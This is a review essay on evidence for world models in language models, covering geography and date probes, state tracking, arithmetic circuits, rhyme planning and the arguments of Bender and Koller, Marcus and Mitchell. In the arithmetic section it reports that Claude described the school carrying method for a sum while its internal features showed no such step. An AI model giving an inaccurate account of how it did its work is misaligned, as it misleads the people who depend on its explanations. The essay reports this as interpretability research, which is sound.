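The probe for the largest model explained 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world (R² = 0.91) when tested on names it had not been fitted to, but only 36% for places in New York City. Nonlinear probes were barely more accurate. Accuracy improved through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models.

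Gurnee and Tegmark raise an objection themselves. The model might represent only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A probe could then assign France's latitude to the France direction, Japan's latitude to the Japan direction, and so on. It would put every place in the middle of its country, and R² would be high. But the map would be in the probe's weights, learned from coordinates the researchers supplied, rather than in the model.

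To test this, they left out one whole country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. Random predictions would give 50%. For the largest model, the error rose from 7% to 16% when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the centre of the data but at the wrong distance. The researchers consider this weak evidence that the model has its own map, which the probe learns to convert to latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that the model might instead have a hierarchy of regions that cross national borders.

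New York City did much worse, with an error of 43% when a borough was left out. Dates did best, and leaving out a whole century of historical figures raised the error only from 11.5% to 11.9%.

To test for causal use, the researchers studied single neurons in the smallest Llama 2 model (7 billion parameters). They gave it prompts ending in "was written in 19", so that the next digit would be the decade, and held one time-related neuron at different values. This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. The neuron therefore affects the model's date predictions, though three examples can't show how reliably.

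The evidence for places is less direct. The researchers switched off neurons related to location and listed the ten passages where the model's predictions suffered most. With one neuron off, the probability of "Europe" after a phrase about one of the tallest active volcanoes fell to about a seventh of its former value. For another neuron, seven of the ten passages were about codes for types of climate. That result fits a neuron that encodes something like latitude, but it also fits one that only responds to descriptions of tropical weather. Switching off a neuron is a cruder test than flipping a disc in Othello-GPT's internal board. A closer equivalent would be to move a city on the language model's internal map and check whether the model's predictions about the climate, time zone and neighbouring cities all changed to match.

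A static map has no sequences of moves that lead to the same state, so the closest equivalent to coherence is that the model should represent a place at the same location whatever text surrounds its name. Asking the model for the coordinates barely changed the probe's accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name noticeably reduced it. The probe can therefore read the map in ordinary contexts, but irrelevant text disrupts the map.

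The shape of these representations may also be more complicated than a single direction for the year. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) uses the same data and the 7-billion-parameter model. It fits a curve through the activations along which release dates run from 1950 to 2020, and a curved surface for places in the United States. Both fits concern whether this information can be decoded from the activations.

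### How much of the map is in the names?

A place's name contains clues to its location. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Names from different languages also use different combinations of letters. The location information that a probe finds in the activations might therefore come only from the spelling of the names.

*How High Is 0.6?* measures this with the same kind of floor it uses for Othello. Here the floor is the accuracy of ordinary classifiers given only how often each group of two to four characters occurs in the name. The table compares this floor with the R² that Gurnee and Tegmark published for Llama 2. The last two columns show what share of the gap between the floor and a perfect score the probe closes.

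| Names | Spelling alone | Probe, 7 billion parameters | Probe, 70 billion | Gap closed, 7 billion | Gap closed, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 70% | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 46% | 58% |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 75% | 86% |
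| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21% | 54% |

Spelling accounts for more than half of the raw scores for the world and the United States, but the probes recover most of what spelling leaves out, so the claim about geography still holds at these scales. The calculation is strict in one respect, because it compares the probes with perfect predictions, which may not be possible from a name alone. A better classifier, though, might predict more from spelling and raise the baseline.

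The claim fails this test for New York City. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that sufficiently large models might form detailed maps of individual cities, because the largest model did relatively well on New York. That model's score is no better than the floor, given the uncertainty, and the smaller model's score is below it. A larger model may just be better at using the borough names and street numbers in the text. Llama 2 could still have a map of New York, but the probe scores are no evidence of one.

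A more demanding version of the objection is that the model's map may come from the training text's tendency to mention neighbouring places together. Researchers had recovered rough maps from such patterns long before large language models. In 2012, Louwerse and Benesh recovered the layout of the fictional Middle-earth from the text of *The Lord of the Rings*. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that the earlier work on real geography covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Their point about accuracy is fair, but their own data is much larger and their models learned from trillions of words, so simple word counts might also do better with more text. The spelling floor can't settle this, because it contains no information about which names occur together.

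Such an origin would not obviously count against a world model. 40,000 places form about 780 million pairs, and two coordinates per place would summarise much of the information in the text about those pairs. A network pushed to predict text efficiently might well learn something like a map. The map would probably be distorted wherever the way people write about places doesn't match geography. For example, two towns on opposite sides of a closed border may be close together but rarely appear in the same text. If the model still places them close together, it has inferred more than which names occur together.

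Testing a probe on a different kind of text can also show whether it has found more than wording. *How High Is 0.6?* gives an example from published work on whether models represent the truth of statements. Probes trained on a model's activations for comparisons between numbers judged 97% of translations from Spanish correctly, while a classifier trained on the wording of the same comparisons was at chance, 49%. But published probes for a user's age, gender, education and social class did little or no better than classifiers given only the words of the conversation. A similar test for geography, leaving out whole countries when training a probe, had mixed results.

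Some accounts of language models treat the Llama 2 result as stronger evidence than it is. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, an opinion paper that predates the spelling floors, cites it alongside Othello-GPT as evidence of rich internal representations of the world. Dubois also argues that every language model is formally a world model whose states are sequences of tokens and whose only action is to add another token. That definition is consistent, but its world is the text itself, so it would apply equally to a model that had no information about cities.

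### Two ways to follow a shuffle

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied whether a model can keep track of change, which maps and dates don't test. They trained models to follow a shuffle. Each of a million sequences contained 100 rearrangements of three or five objects, and the models had to give the order of the objects after every step. Most experiments used Pythia-160M, a small model already trained on ordinary text.

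Here is a short example with three objects, using only swaps.

```
  start                   A B C
  swap places 1 and 2     B A C
  swap places 2 and 3     B C A
  swap places 1 and 2     C B A
  swap places 2 and 3     C A B
```

A person would follow the swaps one by one, but a network can work faster by computing the effects of the first two and the last two at the same time, then combining the results. Each pair of swaps moves the first object to the end and the other two forward one place. The network can compute the second pair's effect without first computing the order of the objects when that pair begins. Moving the first object to the end twice turns ABC into BCA and then CAB.

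This is the associative algorithm. If h(t, ℓ) is the combined effect that the network has computed at step t after layer ℓ, then

h(t, ℓ) = h(t − 2^(ℓ−1), ℓ − 1) · h(t, ℓ − 1),

where the dot means "followed by". Each layer doubles the number of steps covered, so seven layers are enough for 100 steps. Replaying the steps one at a time would take 100 layers.

The other method first finds whether the number of swaps is even or odd, a property called parity. Three objects have six possible orders. An even number of swaps from ABC always gives ABC, BCA or CAB, and an odd number gives one of the other three. The example has four swaps, so parity rules out half of the orders without following any object. Networks that use this method compute parity in their early layers, then combine groups of steps to work out which of the remaining orders is correct.

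Li, Guo and Andreas found one or the other of these methods in their trained models, and no sign of step-by-step replay. Some of the evidence comes from changing the first step of a sequence, which changed the correct answer, and then restoring the original activations for an opening stretch of the sequence at a single layer. In deeper layers, they had to restore exponentially longer stretches to bring back the original answer, as the associative algorithm predicts. In models with the parity shortcut, restoring activations in the middle layers brought back part of the original answer but with the wrong parity. The researchers caution that a network using either method must show the corresponding pattern, but that the pattern doesn't prove a network follows the method exactly.

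Both kinds of model were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences, then accuracy fell steeply. Models without the shortcut generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than models with it. Models with the shortcut still got the parity right after they had begun to get the order wrong. In another experiment, five GPT-2 models were trained on sequences that grew longer in stages. When all five were perfect on 25 steps, the two that used the associative algorithm could already handle 50, but the three that used the shortcut could not.

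Changing only the order of the training examples could change which method a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative algorithm and the parity shortcut. Pythia models tended to learn the associative algorithm if they had first been trained on ordinary text, and the shortcut otherwise. First training a model to predict parity made it more likely to learn the shortcut.

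The parity rule is correct but incomplete, and the models that learned it first did worse on unfamiliar lengths than the others. On familiar lengths, both kinds of model did the task equally well and treated different shuffles that led to the same order alike. Both lost that coherence on unfamiliar lengths. A deflationist would have been partly right about the models that learned parity first and wrong about the others, despite their equal performance on familiar lengths.

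The models had the correct order as a training target at every step, so the experiment shows what transformers can learn but not what they learn from predicting text. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same methods to track situations described in ordinary language.

The associative algorithm also helps explain why Othello-GPT may have needed so many local rules. A network can combine two swaps in advance because their joint effect has a short description that is the same whatever order the objects are in. Combining Othello moves in advance would mean allowing for an enormous number of boards, since the effect of two moves depends on the colours of the discs already in place.

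### Longer texts and current models

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tests newer models on lists of changes to variables, at four levels of difficulty.

| Level | Example of a change | What determines the final value of x |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | x = 4, for good | its only value |
| Replaced values | x = 4, later x = 2 | the last value it received |
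| Values that build on themselves | x = x + 5 | every change since it last received a new value |
| Values from other variables | x and y swap values | the history of both variables |

Shuffling three objects belongs mathematically to the third level and shuffling five to the fourth. The paper proves that an idealised transformer can solve problems of this kind at any length if they belong to the first three levels. If a standard conjecture about circuits is true, those are the only ones it can solve at any length. Trained transformers fell well short of this. Versions with 275 million parameters learned the first two levels at lengths seen in training but did not fully learn the fourth even at those lengths.

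Two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters did well on the first level, reached about 90% on the second and were at chance on the fourth. Small models did almost perfectly on some first-level problems worded one way, but were close to chance when the same problems were worded as changes to spreadsheet cells. This is a clear failure of coherence, since the two texts describe the same changes.

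The researchers also tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash by having them write out the final values. All four did well on the first two levels, but on the third and fourth their performance fell to chance somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

Neither result is much evidence for or against world models. A model can solve the first two levels by finding the last place where a variable received a value, without keeping track of anything in between. On the third and fourth levels, one mistake usually makes the final answer wrong. A model that handled 99.5% of changes correctly would get through 1,000 changes without a mistake less than 1% of the time. A model could therefore track short situations very reliably and still score near zero on the longest lists.

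These tests measure behaviour, so they can't show whether the four models represent the variables internally. The studies that examined internal representations used much smaller or older models. The robot model had 350 million parameters, and most of the shuffling experiments used models with 160 million. The largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion, but the single-neuron experiments used the 7-billion version. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the developers of the four newer models have not published their sizes, so it is easier to compare the models by age than by parameter count.

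## Arithmetic and planning inside language models

Researchers have also traced how models compute their answers, often on tasks as small as adding two numbers, because the answers alone don't reveal the method. Addition suits the dispute because it is clear what each camp should look for. A compact procedure would work for every pair of numbers, while a bag of heuristics would consist of many rules that each cover some pairs.

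### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. The network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and has to give the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours.

On an ordinary clock, seven hours after 8 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 7 adds another 210. The total of 450 degrees is a full turn plus 90 degrees, which is the position of the 3. The network does the same with cosines and sines. If w is the angle for one hour, it turns a and b into the cosines and sines of wa and wb, then combines them using the identities

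cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The last step gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. For any given c, this score is a weighted sum of the two values above.

With one dial, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next best. With 113 numbers, the next best would score 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from several dials that turn at different speeds. The table shows how a second dial, turning 150 degrees per hour, would help on the ordinary clock.

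| Candidate answer to 8 + 7 | Dial at 30° per hour | Dial at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 or 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 12 or 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 or 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 10 or 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With the first dial alone, the right answer leads by 0.13. With both, it leads by 1.

The trained network used five frequencies, and a sum of five cosine terms explained 95% of the variation in its scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores clearly hurt performance. Removing everything else reduced prediction error by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

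The network first memorised the answers in its training set, which contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. This took about 1,400 passes through the set. Over the next 8,000 passes, the rotation method gradually formed, but accuracy on new pairs stayed poor, and only afterwards rose to nearly 100%. During those 8,000 passes, a test on new pairs would have supported the deflationary reading, even though there was growing evidence against it inside the network.

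Memorising still worked on the training pairs, but it needed larger weights, which the training procedure penalised. Without this penalty or a similar one, the networks did not make the transition. A network can therefore move from a shortcut to a compact algorithm even if the shortcut still works, provided that the algorithm incurs a smaller penalty.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in a network that generates images of the answers, so the method isn't limited to transformers that output tokens. But these networks learned only modular addition. A language model is trained on sums mixed with all kinds of other text, so it may be less likely to develop a dedicated procedure.

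### Small rules in Llama 3

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for such a procedure in four language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. Their problems, such as "226 − 68 =", covered all four basic operations and used numbers up to 300.

To find the parts that matter, the researchers ran the model on one problem and replaced a single component's output with that component's output on a second problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the prediction moved from 158, the answer to the first problem, towards 38, the answer to the second, the component was important. Only a few attention heads mattered much, and the main ones each copied one of the two numbers or the operator to the last position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer.

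The researchers next replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activation and computed

faithfulness = (S_circuit − S_none) / (S_model − S_none),

where S is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any answer, measured with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact and with the whole model intact. The result was 0.96. This does not mean that 96% of answers stayed correct, because a correct answer could come close to the top score and still lose.

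Within the circuit, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or 3,200 over the 16 layers. The table gives examples.

| Operation | The neuron fires when | Answers it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | the result is between 150 and 180 | numbers in that range |
| Subtraction | the result is a multiple of 8 | 192, 384, 288 |
| Subtraction | the two numbers are equal | 0 |
| Addition | the result has a 6 in the tens place | 164, 163, 464 |
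| Addition | one of the numbers leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 | mostly numbers ending in 2 |

A few such rules can together determine an answer. For 226 − 68, one rule might favour results between 150 and 180, another results ending in 8, and a third results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 satisfies all three. These rules are incomplete, whereas the Othello neuron L1N421 follows a rule that is false in some positions. Some arithmetic neurons also fail to fire on problems that their rule covers.

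Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation as heuristics of this kind. The criterion was fairly loose, requiring only a 60% overlap between the problems a neuron responded to most and those a rule covered. The classification also describes when a neuron fires without explaining how the network detects that condition. Whether a result is a multiple of 8 depends on the exact values of both numbers, so some part of the network has to combine them precisely.

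As expected, when the researchers switched off all neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems covered by that rule fell by an average of 29% from a starting level of 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so the model can usually still answer correctly after losing one type. In another of the models, Pythia-6.9B, they switched off neurons from several types that applied to the same problem. Switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

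The researchers also tested why Llama3-8B makes mistakes. On average, more neurons applied to the problems it got wrong than to the ones it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support. The researchers had suspected instead that too few rules applied to the problems it got wrong. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither follow a robust algorithm nor memorise their answers. Memorisation seems unlikely because there are more than 90,000 addition problems in this range and only 3,200 important neurons.

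### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reach a different conclusion about some of the same models. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number a roughly as

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where the matrix C places these nine values in the activations. The cosines and sines are four dials that complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. The first entry grows steadily with a, which stretches the circles into a kind of helix.

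For 36 + 59, the dial with period 10 would start at 6, move forward by 9 and stop at 5, the last digit of the sum. The dial with period 100 would stop at 95. That dial has the same position for 95 and 195, but the steadily growing entry has a different value for each.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number and replaced that number's activations with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.21. Substituting the real activations for the right number raised it by 8.34, and substituting a fitted polynomial with the same number of terms as the helix raised it by 3.09. Removing the helix from the activations hurt performance about as much as removing all the information at that position.

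They then traced the computation through the network. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. When the researchers replaced those neurons' inputs with formulas based on the helix, the network kept about three quarters of that performance.

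The researchers suspect that the network uses the same trigonometric identities as the small transformer to build the sum's helix, but they couldn't isolate that computation.

They also offer a reason for GPT-J to use dials. A straight line fit the model's internal representations of numbers almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.997. Yet adding along that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums under 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. Small errors in position along the line are enough to make the sum wrong, and dials with short periods may correct them.

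### Do the two accounts conflict?

Both papers studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the choice of models can't be the only reason the papers differ. Much of their evidence is compatible. For example, if a neuron fires when a sum ends in 5, its activation repeats every ten numbers. One paper would classify the neuron as a heuristic about digits, and the other would model it as responding to a position on the dial with period 10.

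The two papers also focus on overlapping layers of GPT-J. Nikankin and colleagues took their neurons from layer 17 onwards, and according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, layers 19 to 27 read the answer from the finished helix. Many of the heuristics may therefore help convert a sum the network already represents into an output token. Othello-GPT's pattern neurons seem to do something similar when they convert a board into legal moves.

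They do disagree about how the network obtains the sum. A rotation would be a compact algorithm, but Kantamneni and Tegmark have not shown how the network performs it, and many local rules could also produce a helix. They acknowledge that the models may combine rotation with other methods. The sum's helix had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they think this model probably uses a modified method. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

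GPT-J's results on larger numbers are also evidence against a fully general algorithm. It solved 80.5% of sums with numbers up to 99 in one study and 23% of those with numbers up to 300 in the other. Some of the difference comes from the prompts, because Kantamneni and Tegmark added an instruction that improved accuracy. But they also found that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from smaller ones, so its method may not work as well on them.

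### Two paths to 95

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a second network to imitate the model's feed-forward layers using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They traced how these features influence one another on a given prompt, and tested the resulting diagrams by changing features in the original model.

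For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel.

| Path | Input | Intermediate step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | a number near 36 and one near 60 | add the two rough values | the sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 | look up 6 + 9 | the sum ends in 5 |

The nearest numbers to 92 that end in 5 are 95, which is 3 away, and 85, which is 7 away, so the answer is 95. The method doesn't need to carry a 1 from the ones to the tens, because the first path already approximates the whole sum.

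If the rough estimate were off by too much, the answer would have the right last digit but be wrong by 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that more than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers in their tests were off by exactly 10. They found no sign that carrying was the problem, and traced the errors to the step that reads the answer from the helix. The two models may work differently, but both seem to get the last digit right more easily than the approximate size of the answer.

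When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in school, including carrying the 1. The features they found in its computation of the sum showed no such step. A model's explanation of its arithmetic is therefore poor evidence of how it does the arithmetic.

The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in texts that don't look like sums, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model uses the feature to predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 36 plus 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The lookup is a memorised rule about single digits, but the model can apply it wherever a task requires addition.

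### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude chooses a rhyme only at the end of the line, as might be expected of a model trained to predict the next word. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line ending in "habit" instead. The planned word also affected the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted the comparison that starts with "like", and suppressing them changed that part of the line too. These interventions worked only at the line break.

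The researchers then inserted features for either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 random poems. The new line ended in the inserted word 70% of the time. After a first line ending in "light", for example, the model originally wrote a line ending in "night", but with "green" inserted it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which fits the inserted word but no longer rhymes. A deflationist who expects only correlations with preceding text struggles to explain why an inserted word would influence the whole line.

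The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the model doesn't always plan or the method misses some plans. More generally, they say that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published examples are successes that capture only a small part of what the model does. The diagrams also take the attention patterns as given, without explaining them. A computation made up of thousands of weak rules would probably be harder to turn into a readable diagram, so the published cases may make the model look more orderly than it is.

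### Planning in newer and smaller models

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in Qwen-3, a family of openly available models. Ameisen had also worked on the Claude study. To count as planning, they require a representation of a later word that causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. They argue that reading a future word from the activations is not enough to establish planning, since the output of a program that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 can be predicted even though the program does not plan.

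The simplest test uses the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", but a model can reliably choose "an" over "a" only if it has already selected the noun. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest models always chose "a", and the models in between improved with size.

The larger models had features for "accountant" before they produced the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger made it much more likely, even in mid-sized models that had got the answer wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". The models seem to rely on a surface statistic by default, using "a" because it is more common, and to switch to "an" when the planned noun requires it.

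The results for poetry were weaker than Claude's. The larger Qwen-3 models completed at least half of the couplets with a rhyme and often identified a rhyme in advance, but rarely adapted the rest of the line to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that changing a feature at the line break could steer the rhyme in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size. Producing a rhyme therefore isn't evidence of planning it at the line break, and Claude's method may not be typical. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates positions where a probe can read the rhyme from those where changing the activations redirects it. The same distinction applies to Othello-GPT, where a board state that a probe can decode may differ from one that affects the model's predictions.

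### Rules that produce facts, and facts that the model uses

In another example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude used both an intermediate step and a shortcut to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which contributed to the answer "Austin", but the Dallas features also connected directly to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", so it was using the state to find the capital despite having a shortcut.

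A model can use such facts without including them in its output. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9" by default. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the 4 + 5 features also feed into the computation that leads to 27.

Heuristics can also produce such facts, as they do for Othello-GPT's board. In Claude's addition, an approximation puts the sum near 92, a memorised table gives its last digit as 5, and the answer depends on both.

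But a sum or the name of a state is much simpler than an Othello position, and using one correctly is a lesser achievement than tracking a whole game. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results include something close to a test of coherence. At some layers of GPT-J, a helix that depended only on the sum preserved the information needed for the answer better than a general summary of the activations with three times as many dimensions. At those layers, the network seems to treat 36 + 59 and 40 + 55 largely alike, as it should if it represents the sum and not just the two numbers.

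## What was claimed and predicted from each reading

Some of the best-known claims about language models are older than most of this evidence. They tend to combine a claim about mechanism (for example, that a model has no internal chessboard) with a forecast about performance (that it will make illegal moves). The claim and the forecast need separate evidence, because a model may make the expected mistakes for some other reason, or avoid them without having the capacity it was said to lack.

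### The octopus on the telegraph line

Bender and Koller's argument from 2020 starts with a definition. The form of language is whatever one can observe of it, such as sounds or marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language,

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, the things that speakers want to convey. To understand an expression is to get from it to the intent behind it. Text contains the expressions but not the intents, so a system trained only on text sees one half of every pair. Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn how the halves go together.

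They illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself. It gets through small talk, but Bender and Koller describe two tasks that are beyond it:

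- A invents a coconut catapult, sends building instructions and asks how B's version worked. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it can't build one. It sends back some praise that B has used for similar messages. A may accept this reply, but only because she reads a meaning into it.
- A bear attacks A, who has nothing but a few sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus has never come across anything like this, and no reply it has overheard will help.

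Bender and Koller also gave examples from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which produced no useful answer to the message about the bear and did badly on "Three plus five equals". They argued that no model trained only on text could do this arithmetic. They expected that a system trained only on Java programs, without the programs' inputs or outputs, would be unable to run one.

*To Dissect an Octopus* points out that the two island scenarios are illustrations, not diagnostic tests. The argument rests on the definition of meaning, so a system could give A excellent advice about the bear without refuting the argument. The arithmetic forecast, by contrast, can be checked, and it was wrong. GPT-J, trained only on text, solved most of the sums Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it.

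The Java forecast is harder to settle. Jin and Rinard's robot model seems to represent the effects of commands, but its training data included the state of the world before and after each program. Bender and Koller could fairly say that it had seen some of the meaning as well as the form. They could say the same about current chatbots, many of which also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, so a chatbot that responds well to the bear example no longer cleanly tests the octopus argument.

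Othello-GPT bears on one step of the argument, the inference that a learner can't recover what its training data omits. The move lists omit the board, but the network reconstructed it. It recovered only the board's structure, though, because nothing in the lists distinguishes Othello played with discs from the same game played with coins. The octopus might similarly work out how coconuts relate to ropes and trees but still be unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

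Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, recommends that students who read the argument also engage with the natural replies to it. One reply is that a speaker can refer to an object without being able to pick it out. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other people's use of the word fixes what it refers to. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal that language models inherit reference in the same way from the people who wrote their training text. The octopus's "coconut" would then refer to coconuts because A's and B's did. But they add that the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who helped develop this view, also required speakers to intend to refer to the same kind of thing as other speakers, and it is unclear whether a language model can have such an intention.

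Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem of intentions with a model that writes of a retiring chief executive, "She left the company in a strong position." The sentence could mean that the company was doing well or that she was. A human author would normally have meant one or the other, but Millière and Buckner doubt that there is a fact about which one the model meant. Research on planning helps a little with this question. Lindsey and colleagues could identify a word that Claude had chosen before it wrote the line leading up to that word. A researcher might likewise find that a model's activations represent only one reading of the sentence, though that would still fall short of an intention to tell somebody something.

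### Marcus on chess without a board

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) defines a world model as a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of a set of entities in some part of the world. He gives the example of an ant that tracks its position as it wanders so that it can return directly to its nest. Every ordinary chess program also has such a model, a board that it updates after each move.

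Marcus claims that language models have nothing comparable. He argues that nobody can point to the place where a network stores everything it has read about a character in a story, or to the procedure that updates this information. He expects language models to play chess openings well, because they can imitate the many examples in their training data, but to get lost by the middle of the game, when positions are rarely familiar.

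His examples fit that expectation. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 tried to capture a knight with a pinned pawn, which would have exposed its own king to the queen. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3 to play illegal moves after four moves in one case and six in another. ChatGPT correctly explained that a queen can't jump over a knight, but made such a move in a game. This last case suggests that a model may have learned to state a rule from text about chess without using what it learned when it chooses a move.

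The illegal moves are weaker evidence for the claim about mechanism, because a network can represent the board and still make mistakes. Marcus called Othello the only solid result of this kind and wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had found such a model in a more complicated game, but Karvonen's paper on chess had appeared the year before. Karvonen's networks also learned only by predicting the next token, yet they tracked the board and almost always moved legally, so next-token prediction itself can't be what stops o3 from following a game. Perhaps chess makes up so little of a general model's training data that the model gains almost nothing by learning to track the board.

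Marcus's definition may also exclude more than he intends. Read strictly, it would rule out Othello-GPT because of its architecture, however accurately the model represented the board. A transformer can use what it computed for earlier moves, but it doesn't keep one stored board and update it. Dubois lists this as a difference between language models and other world models.

Newer evidence on chess is thin. *ChessBench*, a note from July 2026, argues that frontier models still can't maintain an adequate model of the board. It reports that Claude Opus made legal moves 8% of the time unaided and 73% of the time when given a list of the legal moves. The note names Claude.ai as its author, so these figures need independent confirmation.

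Even if the figures are right, they don't separate trouble tracking the board from other causes of illegal moves. A program that picked moves at random from the list would always play legally without knowing any chess. Something other than a missing board must therefore explain the 27% of moves that were still illegal with the list, and it may also have caused some of the failures without the list. Showing the model the current position but not the legal moves would be more informative. If its moves then became mostly legal, it probably had trouble tracking the board. If they didn't, it might have trouble with the rules or the required format.

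### Mitchell on the evidence, LeCun on the limits

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was more cautious. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* (2025), she began with older neural networks that had learned shortcuts instead of the concepts researchers wanted to teach them. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* introduces the Othello studies as perhaps the most widely cited evidence that language models learn more than shortcuts.

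Mitchell (2025), in *Evidence For (and Against) Emergent World Models in LLM*, concludes that there is not yet strong evidence for abstract world models in language models. She accepts some evidence from narrow domains such as Othello, chess and mazes, but also sees evidence that the networks' abilities come from large "bags of heuristics" instead of human-like internal models.

This is a judgement about the evidence as of February 2025, not a forecast that later results could refute. Its weak point is the contrast between heuristics and world models. Lin and colleagues found heuristics in Othello-GPT that help compute the board state, which the network then uses. Finding heuristics is therefore a good reason to doubt that the network's world model is human-like, but not that the network has one.

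Mitchell also proposes asking which questions an agent should be able to answer using a given world model, and how easily. Later tests of Othello networks suggest that these are better questions than whether a world model exists. In tests by Vafa and colleagues, for example, learning the game helped networks count discs, but they still tended to confuse boards that allowed the same legal moves.

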